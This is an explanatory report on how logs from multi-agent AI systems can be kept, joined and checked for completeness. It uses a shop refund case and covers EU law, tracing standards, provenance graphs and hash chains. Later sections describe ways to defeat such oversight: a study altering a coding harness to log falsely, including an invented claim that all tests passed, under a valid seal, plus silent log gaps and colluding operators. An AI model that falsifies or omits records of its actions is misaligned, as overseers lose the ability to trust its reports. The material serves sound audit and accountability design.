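The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would apply because the email disclosed Tom Hale's address to a stranger. The shop is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. It must document the facts of such a breach, its effects and what the shop did to remedy it. Suppliers that handle the data on the shop's behalf are processors, and their contracts must oblige them to give the shop the information it needs to show that the processing was lawful. Hale can ask who received his data. But the GDPR doesn't require a log of each agent's run,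 so the shop might have to answer questions that its records don't cover.

The position changes if the same system also assesses customers' creditworthiness to decide who may pay in instalments, because that is an Annex III purpose.

| Company | Likely role under the AI Act | Main duty concerning logs |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | Deployer, and also provider if it assembled the system under its own name | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
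| Supplier of the orchestrator | Provider, if it markets the whole system under its name | Build in logging, explain the logs, and keep those it controls for at least six months |
| Suppliers of the other two agents | Third-party suppliers of components | Provide what their written agreements with the provider specify |

The last row contains a gap. Suppose the email agent runs on its supplier's own servers, and only the log there shows which notes the agent received. If neither the shop nor the provider controls that log, the retention rules in Articles 19 and 26 do not reach it. (They would if the supplier were itself the provider of a high-risk system.)

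The European Commission's *Article 25* is meant to deal with such cases. The provider and each supplier must agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. The article does not list a retention period, a common order number or access to the supplier's records, so a careful provider would secure these in the agreement. The Omnibus extended the requirement for an agreement to suppliers of AI models, and made breaches subject to the same tier of fines as breaches of other provider duties. Help Net Security puts the maximum for that tier at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The AI Office may also publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

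Contracts work best when the parties know each other in advance. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act suggest. If an orchestrator can choose an email agent from a public directory while handling a request, there may be no agreement with that agent's supplier. A provider of a high-risk system would have to restrict the choice to suppliers that had already signed a contract, or agree terms with the directory that bind every supplier listed in it.

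Article 25 also covers a shop that buys an ordinary refund agent and later turns it into a credit assessor. The shop becomes the provider, and the original provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified, for example in the terms of sale, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The shop could then have the provider's duties but little of the information needed to fulfil them.

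### A person's right to an explanation

Logging rules mainly serve companies and regulators. A person who wants to know how a system reached a decision about her can use Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and to information about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The right applies at least where no human takes part and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

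The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information company, rated her finances as too weak. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

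The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold an explanation. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An investigator with the authority's powers may therefore see material that is withheld from the person.

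Suppose Dana Reyes had applied to pay by instalments, and the system refused her because the memory search returned a note about Hale's unpaid bill. She would not learn this from a general description of credit scoring. To explain what it did with her data, the shop would have to know which notes the search returned. The GDPR does not require the shop to log this, but without the record the shop may be unable to give a true answer. Even with the record, the shop would know only what the model received, not how the model used it.

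The European Commission's *Article 86* creates a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, even if a person takes part in the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that it may remain secondary to the GDPR. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisations' umbrella group BEUC, goes further and calls for explanations that let consumers effectively challenge a decision. This would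 presumably require information about the individual case.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the starting date of this right as 2 August 2026, and the article is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed. But that chapter contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. If that argument fails, deployers already have to explain decisions by systems that don't yet have to keep logs.

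### Standards still in draft

Companies expected technical standards to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, provided the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Two draft standards cover logging. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, is about AI system logging, and its scope includes a common information model for events. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers both logging and human oversight. Help Net Security reported in spring 2026 that neither was finished.

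A provider that designs its logs now therefore risks having to change them later. The drafts may also not address the hardest problem, which is how an investigator can match events recorded at different companies. Specifying the events a single system must record is not enough for this, because the companies also need shared identifiers and some agreement about who assigns them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity and authentication as a core research priority, Srinivasan reports. A related concept paper considers how existing identity standards could work for multi-agent systems. Applying them this way would help an investigator find out which agent sent a message and who was responsible for it. The initiative is a research programme and does not require anyone to keep a log.

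US state laws do not fill the gap either. Recent laws on AI audits, such as Illinois SB 315, concern developers' practices rather than the logs of individual runs. Such an audit might find that a supplier has a sound logging policy, but it would not show what the supplier's agent did in a particular run.

### A precedent from the stock market

US financial regulators have attempted similar tracing on a very large scale. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators needed months to work out what had happened from many firms' records. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that tracks orders for shares and options from one firm to the next.

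Each broker assigns its own identifier to an order and reports what happens to it. If the broker passes the order to another firm, both firms report the handoff with a shared identifier for the routed order. The central system matches the two reports at each handoff to reconstruct the order's whole history, so no broker needs to know the full route. A separate identifier, derived from a scrambled version of the customer's tax number, links one person's orders across several brokers. Brokers must also keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time.

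This method would solve part of the shop's problem. If the orchestrator and the email agent both logged the same identifier for an assignment, an investigator could match their entries even if two companies held the logs. A handoff that only one side reported would show up as an error. The method would not reveal an exchange that both sides omitted, or a note that one agent left for another in shared memory.

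When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that the industry, mostly brokers, would spend about $2.4 billion to set the system up and $1.7 billion a year afterwards. The central database alone had a budget of roughly $250 million for 2025. Critics also objected on privacy grounds, since the project would have put information about millions of investors in one place. In February 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers. That July, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how to share the costs.

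The cutbacks removed customers' personal details but left in place the identifiers that connect orders across firms. This suggests that a regulator of AI agents could require common identifiers without collecting every message in a central store. In other respects, traceability is easier in finance. A share order has a price, a quantity and a few possible events, while a message between agents can contain almost anything. The SEC also had authority over nearly all the firms involved, and no regulator has comparable authority over everyone who might supply an agent.

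### Whether the law should prescribe the log

Srinivasan argues that lawmakers should make traceability mandatory before serious harms force courts to improvise. She bases this on how several US legal doctrines would apply to a chain of agents from different companies. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The suppliers in such a chain could still blame one another.

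Older legal doctrines are also hard to apply to multi-agent systems. The law on component parts assumes that someone chose a product's parts in advance, but an orchestrator may select other agents as it runs. Rules that hold a principal liable for an agent's acts require the principal to have authorised those acts, and perhaps nobody did if the agents selected one another. Courts can also divide fault among several wrongdoers, but this depends on records of each handoff.

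She therefore proposes that every handoff between agents should leave a record of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. A verifiable identity standard would connect each agent to its developer, and explicit rules would allocate liability between companies.

The proposal would give courts far more evidence about exchanges between suppliers, but it would not have solved the refund case. The email agent got the wrong address from a search of shared memory, which is not a handoff between agents, so even complete handoff records could leave the cause unknown. A mandate based on handoffs would also need to cover reads from and writes to shared stores.

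The law can instead specify the result and leave the format to companies, which is roughly what Article 12 does. A hospital and a bank need different logs, and a list of fields written for today's agents could soon be obsolete. Detailed mandates can also be expensive, as with the securities database, and a small business should not have to buy a logging system built for a stock exchange. Requiring logs to include the content of every message also poses a privacy risk, because it creates more copies of personal data.

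Outcome rules are also weak when the outcome is vague. A company can interpret "events relevant for" identifying risks narrowly, and a regulator may discover the missing field only after an incident. A more precise rule could name the questions that an operator must be able to answer from its records. For an email that discloses personal data, for example, the operator might have to identify the source of the data, the customer it belonged to and the component that selected it. The logs that the shop had on Monday would not meet this rule, though the shop could use any database to comply.

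This works as long as a single company controls all the records. When several companies are involved, none can guarantee the result alone, because each depends on the others to preserve a common identifier. The case for a mandatory format is much stronger in that situation. The format could require only an identifier for the task, an identifier for each handoff or memory access, and the identity of the component responsible. Each company could still design the rest of its log.

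## Joining the logs of separate components into one trace

Even if every component at the shop had kept a perfect log, the investigator would still have five separate files. She would have to put their events in order, pick out the ones that belong to Reyes's refund, and follow the wrong address from file to file. Engineers had good methods for ordering and selecting events long before language models existed. Following the address is still difficult because a model rewrites the text that passes through it.

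### Why clocks can't give the order

Sorting all the entries by time can put them in the wrong order, because every computer has its own clock and the clocks differ. US brokers' clocks may differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, and even that is long enough for two programs to exchange several messages.

In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order that needs no clocks. He wrote a → b for "a happened before b" and gave three rules:

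- If a and b occur in the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
- If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
- If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Take three events at the shop, each with the time its own component logged:

- a: the orchestrator sends the email assignment (10:00:05).
- b: the email agent receives the assignment (10:00:02).
- c: the email agent searches the shared memory (10:00:03).

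The email agent's clock is a few seconds slow, so sorting by time puts its search before the assignment that prompted it. Lamport's rules give the right order. Sending the assignment (a) comes before receiving it (b), so a → b. The email agent received the assignment before it ran the search (c), so b → c, and therefore a → c. If the records agent meanwhile looks up another customer, and no chain of messages connects that lookup with c, Lamport calls the two events concurrent, meaning that his rules place neither before the other.

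Programs can track this order with counters. Each process adds one to its counter at every event and sends the current value with every message. The recipient sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own value and the received value. If a → b, then a has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that a happened before b, because the two events may be concurrent.

The happened-before relation establishes only that one event could have influenced another. It also covers shared memory if one treats the store as a process, so that a write is a message to the store and a search result is a message from it. Friday's write of Tom Hale's note then happened before Monday's search, although no agent handling his refund sent a message to an agent handling hers.

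### Trace, span and parent identifiers

To use the rule about messages, an investigator must match each receipt to its sending. Dapper, a tracing system Google described in a 2010 report, does this with identifiers. It gives each incoming request a trace identifier and records each operation that serves the request as a span. Each span has a start, an end, its own identifier and the identifier of the parent span that caused it, so the spans of one request form a tree. Google put the tracing code into the libraries its programs already used to communicate, so most programmers did not have to write any.

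The identifiers must travel with the request. Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), puts them in a line called `traceparent` at the head of a web request:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The four parts are the format version, the trace identifier, the identifier of the sender's span, and a flag for whether the sender may have recorded the request. The recipient opens its own span and records the sender's span as its parent. When it calls another component, it passes on the same trace identifier with its own span identifier. If one component doesn't pass the line on, everything after it looks like a new, unrelated request.

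Engineers built these systems mainly to find slow servers, which requires only a sample of requests. Dapper's first production version recorded one request in 1,024 on average. At that rate, the shop would almost certainly have no trace of Reyes's refund, so an operator who wants to answer individual complaints has to record every request.

A tree also records only one cause for each operation, but an agent that merges messages acts on several. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system, for example, may write its answer from the reports of five subagents, and a single parent field cannot show all five. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for such records, lets a span link to any number of other spans, including spans in other traces, which turns the tree into a graph. The harness has to create these links, ideally one for each message or note that it puts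 into the model's context.

### Recording where the data came from

W3C's PROV data model, from 2013, provides a vocabulary for recording which data ended up in an output, which links between calls do not show. It has three kinds of object. An entity is a thing, such as a note or an email. An activity uses entities and generates new ones. An agent is responsible for an activity and may be a person, a company or a program. At the shop, the drafting activity used Hale's note and generated the email. The email agent was responsible for the drafting and acted on behalf of the orchestrator.

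PROV has a separate relation for derivation because an activity can use one entity and generate another without the second coming from the first. For example, the email agent also used Reyes's note, but the address did not come from that note.

Wang and colleagues adapt this kind of graph to agents. They define one view with every step of the run and another with only the links between claims and their sources. Two different runs can produce the same second view, so an investigator who has only that view cannot reconstruct how the agents worked. They also add a "candidate" link for cases where content may have flowed into a claim but nobody has recorded whether it supports the claim.

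The record of each write to shared memory should name the writer, the version, and the trace the write belonged to. The record of each read should list the identifier and version of every entry the read returned. An investigator can then match a read with the earlier write, even if they happened months apart and under different trace identifiers.

Hashes help match a passage across logs without copying the text into each one. The hash of Hale's whole note would not match the hash of an email that repeats only one line of it, so the logging program has to hash smaller pieces, such as single fields or overlapping runs of a few words. Before hashing, it should standardise capitals and spaces so that trivial differences don't prevent a match.

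### When everything in the context may matter

Security engineers have long used labels to follow data through a program. Each piece of data carries a label with its sources, and the output of an operation gets the labels of the inputs that it depends on. In ordinary code, one can often read off which inputs those are. A language model computes its output from the whole context, so nobody can rule out in advance that a particular sentence made a difference. If λ(x) is the set of customers whose data may have influenced text x, then the cautious rule for a model's output y, given the pieces of context x₁ to xₙ, is

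λ(y) = λ(x₁) ∪ λ(x₂) ∪ … ∪ λ(xₙ)

The email agent had both notes in its context, so its draft gets the label {Reyes, Hale}. The label is correct, but a draft with the right address or a reply of "done" would have received the same one. The label therefore can't be used to distinguish the leak from a harmless message.

Memory makes the problem worse. Suppose each note starts with one customer's label, and an agent repeatedly merges pairs of notes and saves the results. After ten rounds, a single note may carry the labels of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, customers. Almost every later output would then have a label too long to be useful.

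Matching text across logs misses paraphrases and summaries. It also produces false matches, because a stock phrase such as "refund approved" may appear in hundreds of notes.

A log should therefore record the two kinds of link separately. A link meaning "this note was in the context" is reliable but broad, while one meaning "this text also appears in that note" is narrow and will miss paraphrases. Designers can also avoid some of the problem by having the harness give the model only one customer's notes at a time, which keeps the labels short. For an address, a better option is to have ordinary code copy it from the customer database into the finished email. The model would never handle the address, and the code would show exactly where it came from.

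### Reconstructing the refund

Given such records, an investigator can join the logs in five steps:

1. Collect all entries with the task's trace identifier.
2. Match each message sent with its receipt, and each memory read with the write that created the entry. If a match leads to another trace, collect that one too.
3. Order the events by Lamport's rules, using clock times only as a hint.
4. Build the graph, with an arrow from each event to those that directly depended on it.
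5. Start from the harmful output and walk back along the arrows.

Suppose the shop had improved its logs before Monday to include the identifiers, the text and the results of each memory search. Collecting Monday's trace would then give events M1 to M7 in the table below, which leaves out the payment, the approval and the failed first attempt to send. Matching the memory search with earlier writes to memory would lead to Hale's refund on Friday and add events F1 and F2.

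| Event | What happened | Direct predecessors |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The database returned Hale's record | None |
| F2 | The records agent saved note 17, with Hale's address | F1 |
| M1 | The orchestrator assigned the lookup for Reyes | None |
| M2 | The database returned Reyes's record | M1 |
| M3 | The records agent saved note 21, with Reyes's address | M2 |
| M4 | The orchestrator received "done" and assigned the email | M3 |
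| M5 | A memory search returned notes 17 and 21 | F2, M3, M4 |
| M6 | The email agent wrote a draft with Hale's address | M4, M5 |
| M7 | The email tool sent the draft to Reyes | M6 |

If the memory's clock is slow, M5 may have an earlier timestamp than M4, but the link between them still shows which came first. Walking back from M7 leads to M6, then M4 and M5, then M3 and F2, then M2 and F1, and then M1. The walk therefore excludes no event in the table.

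The investigator can follow only the events that contain the wrong address, which leaves M7, M6, M5, F2 and F1. The address reached the email through note 17, which the records agent had saved on Friday from Hale's customer record. Both the record and the note were correct about Hale. The fault occurred at M5, where the search brought Hale's data into another customer's task.

The same logs would also show whether the database had instead caused the email by returning Hale's record by mistake on Monday, because his address would then appear in M2 and in note 21. The trace still does not prove that the model copied the address from note 17, because the model could in principle have made up a matching address. To test this, the shop could have the email agent write the draft several times with note 17 and several times without it, the kind of comparison Yang and colleagues used.

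### How well an automated walk works

*AgentTrace* (Zhaohui Geoffrey Wang, 2026) tested a program that automates this kind of search. The program builds a graph with three types of arrow: between consecutive actions of the same agent, from a sent message to its receipt, and from an action that produces data to one that uses it. It follows the arrows back from the error for a set number of steps and ranks the events it reaches by a weighted sum of 17 features in five groups. Position in the run has a weight of 0.70, and the pattern of arrows around an event has 0.20. The other three groups, which together have 0.10, are wording such as "error" or "maybe", switches between agents, and stated confidence.

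The test used 550 synthetic runs, each with 8 to 15 actions and one planted fault. The program ranked the faulty action first in 94.9% of them. GPT-4, an older model that received the full trace, found it in 68.5%. The program took 0.12 seconds per trace and GPT-4 took 8.3.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work on real logs. Position features alone found 87.3% of the faults, while the pattern of arrows alone found 34.5%. Wang placed 60% of the faults in the second or third step, so always guessing the same step would be right at most 60% of the time. That 87.3% is so much higher suggests that the generated runs had some further regularity that real runs may lack. Wang argues that early decisions also affect everything that follows in deployed systems, which is plausible, but he did not test the method on production traces.

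Of the program's 28 failures, 12 had more than one plausible cause and 8 had a fault at an unusual position, typically late in the run. The refund has both features, since the search came late on Monday and one could blame either the search or the engineer's decision to keep all customers' notes together. The program finds data links by following references to variables, so it has no variable to follow when a model retypes an address from its context. Wang also assumes that the logs are accurate.

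### What the current formats record

Logs from different suppliers' components can only be joined this way if their formats are compatible. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common fields for calls to agents. Only the type of operation and the model's provider are always mandatory. A program should add the agent's identifier and version, the conversation's identifier and the model's name where they are available. The model's standing instructions and the messages it received are "opt-in", so the operator has to switch them on. This default is reasonable for protecting customers' data, but it means that a shop could follow the conventions completely and still have none of the text that an investigator needs to trace an address.

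Logging every message separately also causes practical problems. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that per-message events flooded the records of long conversations and were hard to query and correlate. It also reports that version 1.39 of OpenTelemetry's conventions added coverage of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and version 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents. The editions on the main website list no operation for writing to memory. OpenTelemetry later added an operation for starting a whole workflow.

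The conventions still have the status "Development", so they may change. Boyu Wang (2026), on the blog of the software company TrueFoundry, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had published no official release there by 21 August. OpenTelemetry also tells developers of existing logging tools to keep producing the older format unless a user chooses the new one. Two components in the same system may therefore use different names for the same field.

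Two protocols define how agents communicate with other components. MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to one another. Both specify messages in transit and leave it to the companies at each end to keep a log. In the 2025 editions of MCP, a reply repeats the identifier of the request, but this identifier has to be unique only within a session, so "request 7" may occur in thousands of sessions. In the 2025 editions of A2A, a message has its own identifier and can name the task it belongs to, but the history of the task's messages is optional. The shop could record the following parts of the refund with each format:

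| Part of the trace | OpenTelemetry | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which call caused another | Trace and parent identifiers | Request identifier, and trace identifiers if the sender adds them | Message identifier, and a task identifier if there is one |
| Text of messages | Opt-in | Passes through, but the protocol does not require a log | Passes through, but the protocol does not require a log |
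| Memory search | Retrieval operation | Only if the memory is an MCP tool | Not covered |
| Memory write | No listed operation before the move | Only if the memory is an MCP tool | Not covered |

A2A omits memory on purpose. It treats each agent as opaque so that companies can let their agents cooperate without revealing how they work. This makes sense commercially, but if the shop had rented its email agent from another company and communicated with it over A2A, the shop might not have been able to see the search that returned Hale's note.

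### When no party sees the whole

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes how gaps between separate logs can look to the people overseeing a system. In one scenario, Agent A's screen shows three tools and Agent B's shows four, but the full sequence has eleven, so at least four appear on neither screen. In another, an agent takes the wrong customer identifier from a conversation and passes it to a second agent, which assumes it is valid and looks up the wrong person's account. The researchers also warn that joining the records is not enough if the viewer then collapses a chain of tool calls into one line such as "Analyze data". A generative model drafted the scenarios and an expert reviewed them, so the failures are plausible, but there is no evidence of how often they occur.

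Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a way to join records across companies. They take the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user receives a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To find out which of the three agents was at fault, each party would log its own part, in four types of record:

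- Interaction records contain prompts, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents.
- Action records contain what a tool or service did, logged at the point where the action took effect.
- Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, for what purpose and with what limits.
- Authorization transition records show each change in permissions, so that an auditor can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

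Each request would carry an "audit context" that connects the records. It would contain a trace identifier, the identifier of the preceding event, the acting component, the person it acts for, and the chain of earlier actors, which no later actor may shorten or reorder. The W3C's Trace Context could carry part of this but would need extra fields for identity and permissions. A service would log the request as it arrived, without relying on the agent's account of it. The airline's record could then show whether the booking agency had asked for business class.

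The proposal would help less with the refund. None of the four types is specifically for memory, although the shop could log reads and writes as actions. In the examples, each record names only one preceding event. The draft email, however, depended on both an assignment and a search, and the search returned a note from a different trace. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their field names as placeholders, so a later version could allow a list of preceding events.

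Two authors submitted the document to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as an individual Internet-Draft, which has no standing as a standard. They published the first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, in May 2026. The current version dates from September and expires in March 2027. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, also asked the IETF for a session that could have led to a working group, but the IETF declined in July. Such a design can show that joining records across companies is feasible, but it is no evidence that any company does so.

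The September version adds an option for agents to exchange records over the connections they already use, with each company storing its own copy. This option needs no independent store but requires more trust in each company. Kühlewind and Birkholz also acknowledge that their architecture has no solution for a service that refuses to record what happened, or for operators who all collude. If the airline kept no record, the user could follow the booking only as far as the agency's last message.

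## Testing whether a log is complete and true

Tracing the email back to Hale's note only works if the logs are true and complete. A log can be wrong because somebody edited it later, or because the program that wrote it left something out or recorded something false. Engineers have good defences against later edits, but a log that was wrong from the start is much harder to detect, because it is often the only account of the run.

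### What a hash chain protects

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If eᵢ is the text of entry i and H is the hash function, then the hash of entry i is

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the shop's memory had kept such a log of Monday's search. The invented hashes below have four characters each, while real ones usually have 64.

| Entry | Text | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
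|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The email agent searched for "lamp refund" | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | The search returned notes 17 and 21 | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | The email agent received the notes | b402 | 59da |

An employee who wants to hide that the search returned Hale's note changes entry 2 to "The search returned note 21". The hash of entry 2 is now, say, e83f, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, b402. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

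However, the employee can repair the chain by replacing b402 with e83f in entry 3 and recomputing that entry's hash, which becomes 1d67. The log then passes every check. In a longer log she would have to recompute every later hash, but a computer does this quickly. She could also delete entry 3 without repairing anything, because the first two entries are still a valid chain. A chain therefore reveals a careful edit only if somebody the editor doesn't control has kept one of the old hashes.

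### Signatures, timestamps and witnesses

A digital signature limits who can repair the chain. The signer computes the signature from the entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. If the shop rents storage for its logs, the storage company can't sign an edited entry in the shop's name, but the shop can, because it holds the private key.

A trusted timestamp makes it harder for the shop to rewrite its own log. On Monday the shop sends the latest hash, 59da, to a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time without seeing the entries. If somebody rewrites the log on Wednesday, its latest hash becomes 1d67, and the shop can't get a Monday timestamp for that hash. But a dishonest shop could prepare two versions on Monday, have both timestamped, and later show whichever looked better.

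A witness that keeps a single running list prevents this. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), an article about an open-source logging program for agents, describes a witness as a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. For the log above, the witness would store 3 and 59da. Deleting an entry would change the number, and replacing one would change the hash. The shop could still rewrite anything it had logged since the witness last stored these values, so the witness should store them often.

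A witness can reveal that an entry has disappeared, but not that the program never wrote one. It is therefore only part of the answer to a chain's inability to prove that every record was written, though Zorz presents it as the whole answer. The program's developer, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the project with a paid witness service, so he has a financial interest in the demand for witnesses.

The witness has to be independent of the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders must still trust the operator if an append-only log stays within the operator's domain. Like *Agent Flight Recorder*, it proposes storing hashes on a blockchain, but it says timestamping services and public transparency logs may offer similar protection under different trust assumptions. For a shop, sending an auditor one hash a day would probably be enough.

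### One company's draft format

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) shows how these parts fit into a log format. It is an individual Internet-Draft from one company, CyberSecAI Ltd, not a standard. The March 2026 version was due to expire on 29 September.

Each entry has eleven mandatory fields, including the agent's identifier and version, the session, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous entry. The seven types of action are tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations, escalations, errors, and lifecycle events such as the start of a session. Signatures are optional. To verify a log, an auditor recomputes every hash, checks any signatures, and confirms that no timestamp is earlier than the one before it and that each entry refers to the previous one.

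A session should end with a closing entry that contains a hash of the whole chain and, preferably, the number of entries. Sharif recommends storing the session's hash in a separate append-only system, which would let an outside party act as witness. But the closing entry is only recommended, and if an agent crashes before writing one, a monitoring program should add a substitute. An operator could hide entries by cutting off the end of a log and blaming a crash, unless a witness held a hash from later in the session.

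The format would help with some of the shop's problems. It forbids raw inputs and outputs in log entries and stores their hashes instead, so the entry for Monday's search would not show Hale's address. If the shop had kept the returned notes separately, it could use the hash to confirm that they were the originals. The draft requires the orchestrator to log that it delegated a task to the email agent, but defines no matching entry for the email agent's receipt of the task, so an omission by the orchestrator could go unnoticed. The draft also places the AI Act's six-month retention rule in Article 12 instead of Article 19, an error that a formal review would probably have caught.

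### The delay from logging every action

A program that intercepts every tool call can log each call before it runs, and the delay can be small. Aegis, the program with the partial Auditability Card, allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. They estimate that a model takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

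In the same evaluation, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that its developers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The developers took these measurements themselves, and a test of consecutive calls doesn't show how Aegis would perform under heavy load. Aegis can't log tool calls that bypass it.

### When both sides log each message

PeerReview, which Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel published in 2007, is a method for detecting faults in networks of computers that don't trust one another. Each computer keeps its own hash chain of the messages it sends and receives. With two of the shop's agents, it would work like this:

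1. The orchestrator logs that it is sending the email assignment. It sends the assignment with a signature over the latest hash in its chain.
2. The email agent verifies the signature and logs that it received the assignment. It returns an acknowledgement signed over the latest hash in its own chain.
3. Each agent keeps the other's signature.

If the orchestrator later deletes its entry and repairs its chain, the chain no longer matches the signed hash that the email agent holds, which reveals the deletion. If the email agent denies having received the assignment, the orchestrator can produce the acknowledgement. If the email agent never acknowledges the message, the orchestrator can't prove that it arrived. PeerReview then has other computers request a response from the email agent's computer, which stays marked as suspect until it responds.

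PeerReview also assigns witnesses to each computer. They collect its signed hashes and replay its log through a correct copy of its program to check whether the copy sends the same messages. This requires a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and language models generally don't. An investigator could replay the harness's code with the recorded model outputs, but that would not show that the model produced them.

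The method also fails if both parties agree to leave something out. The shop runs both agents and holds both keys, so it could rewrite both logs. PeerReview is more useful when the agents belong to different companies, especially if each has an incentive to blame the other.

### A false log with a valid seal

A valid seal doesn't show that a log is true, because a program can write something false and then seal it. In *HEARSAY*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with aider, a harness for coding agents. They sealed aider's log with a hash chain and changed the program to log falsely during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph, attributed to the model, claiming that all the tests had passed on a second try. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as expected from the way it works.

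Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found no log that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three frameworks had an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and in one case also computed the log's checksum. The other thirteen had nothing comparable.

A language model made these judgements and had to cite the file and line for each one. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that qualified. The human check was weaker, because two people agreed with the first model on 26 of 33 other judgements, just below the researchers' minimum of 80%, and did not review the one about outside checking. The sample includes only coding frameworks with public source code, which excludes products such as Claude Code, and four of the frameworks are nearly dormant.

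Logs can also have gaps when the program writing them isn't designed to hide anything. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but its saved log omits both the reply and the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the logs, and 19 of the runs had gaps. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of the missing calls because they came in a batch and 14 because they contained an argument it didn't accept. The other two were unexplained.

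Among 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, although nothing in them looked wrong. Of these, 31 came from SWE-agent. At the shop, a similar fault could remove an email agent's first, rejected attempt to send a message from the log, and an investigator would have no reason to suspect that the attempt had happened.

### What readers can tell from the log alone

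Dai and colleagues tested how much a reader can learn from a coding harness's own log by running five harnesses on fourteen tasks. Eight tasks were based on real production faults, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs. Each harness did each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for at most seven minutes. The researchers repeated all 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and did another 84 with GPT-5.5, using three of the harnesses.

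Three models then read the logs of the first 140 runs. They also received the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes made by the end of it, neither of which the harness had written. Claude Sonnet 5 named the underlying fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. Five people each read one log per task, and a majority of them named the fault in 11 of 14 tasks. Given only the final code, no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs.

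The logs were useful, although the percentages depend on which model grades the answers. An answer counted as correct if two of three grading models accepted it. The strictest grader accepted between 49% and 72% of answers, depending on the reader. Some of the success also came from the two items the harness hadn't written, since Claude could name the fault in 64% of runs from those alone.

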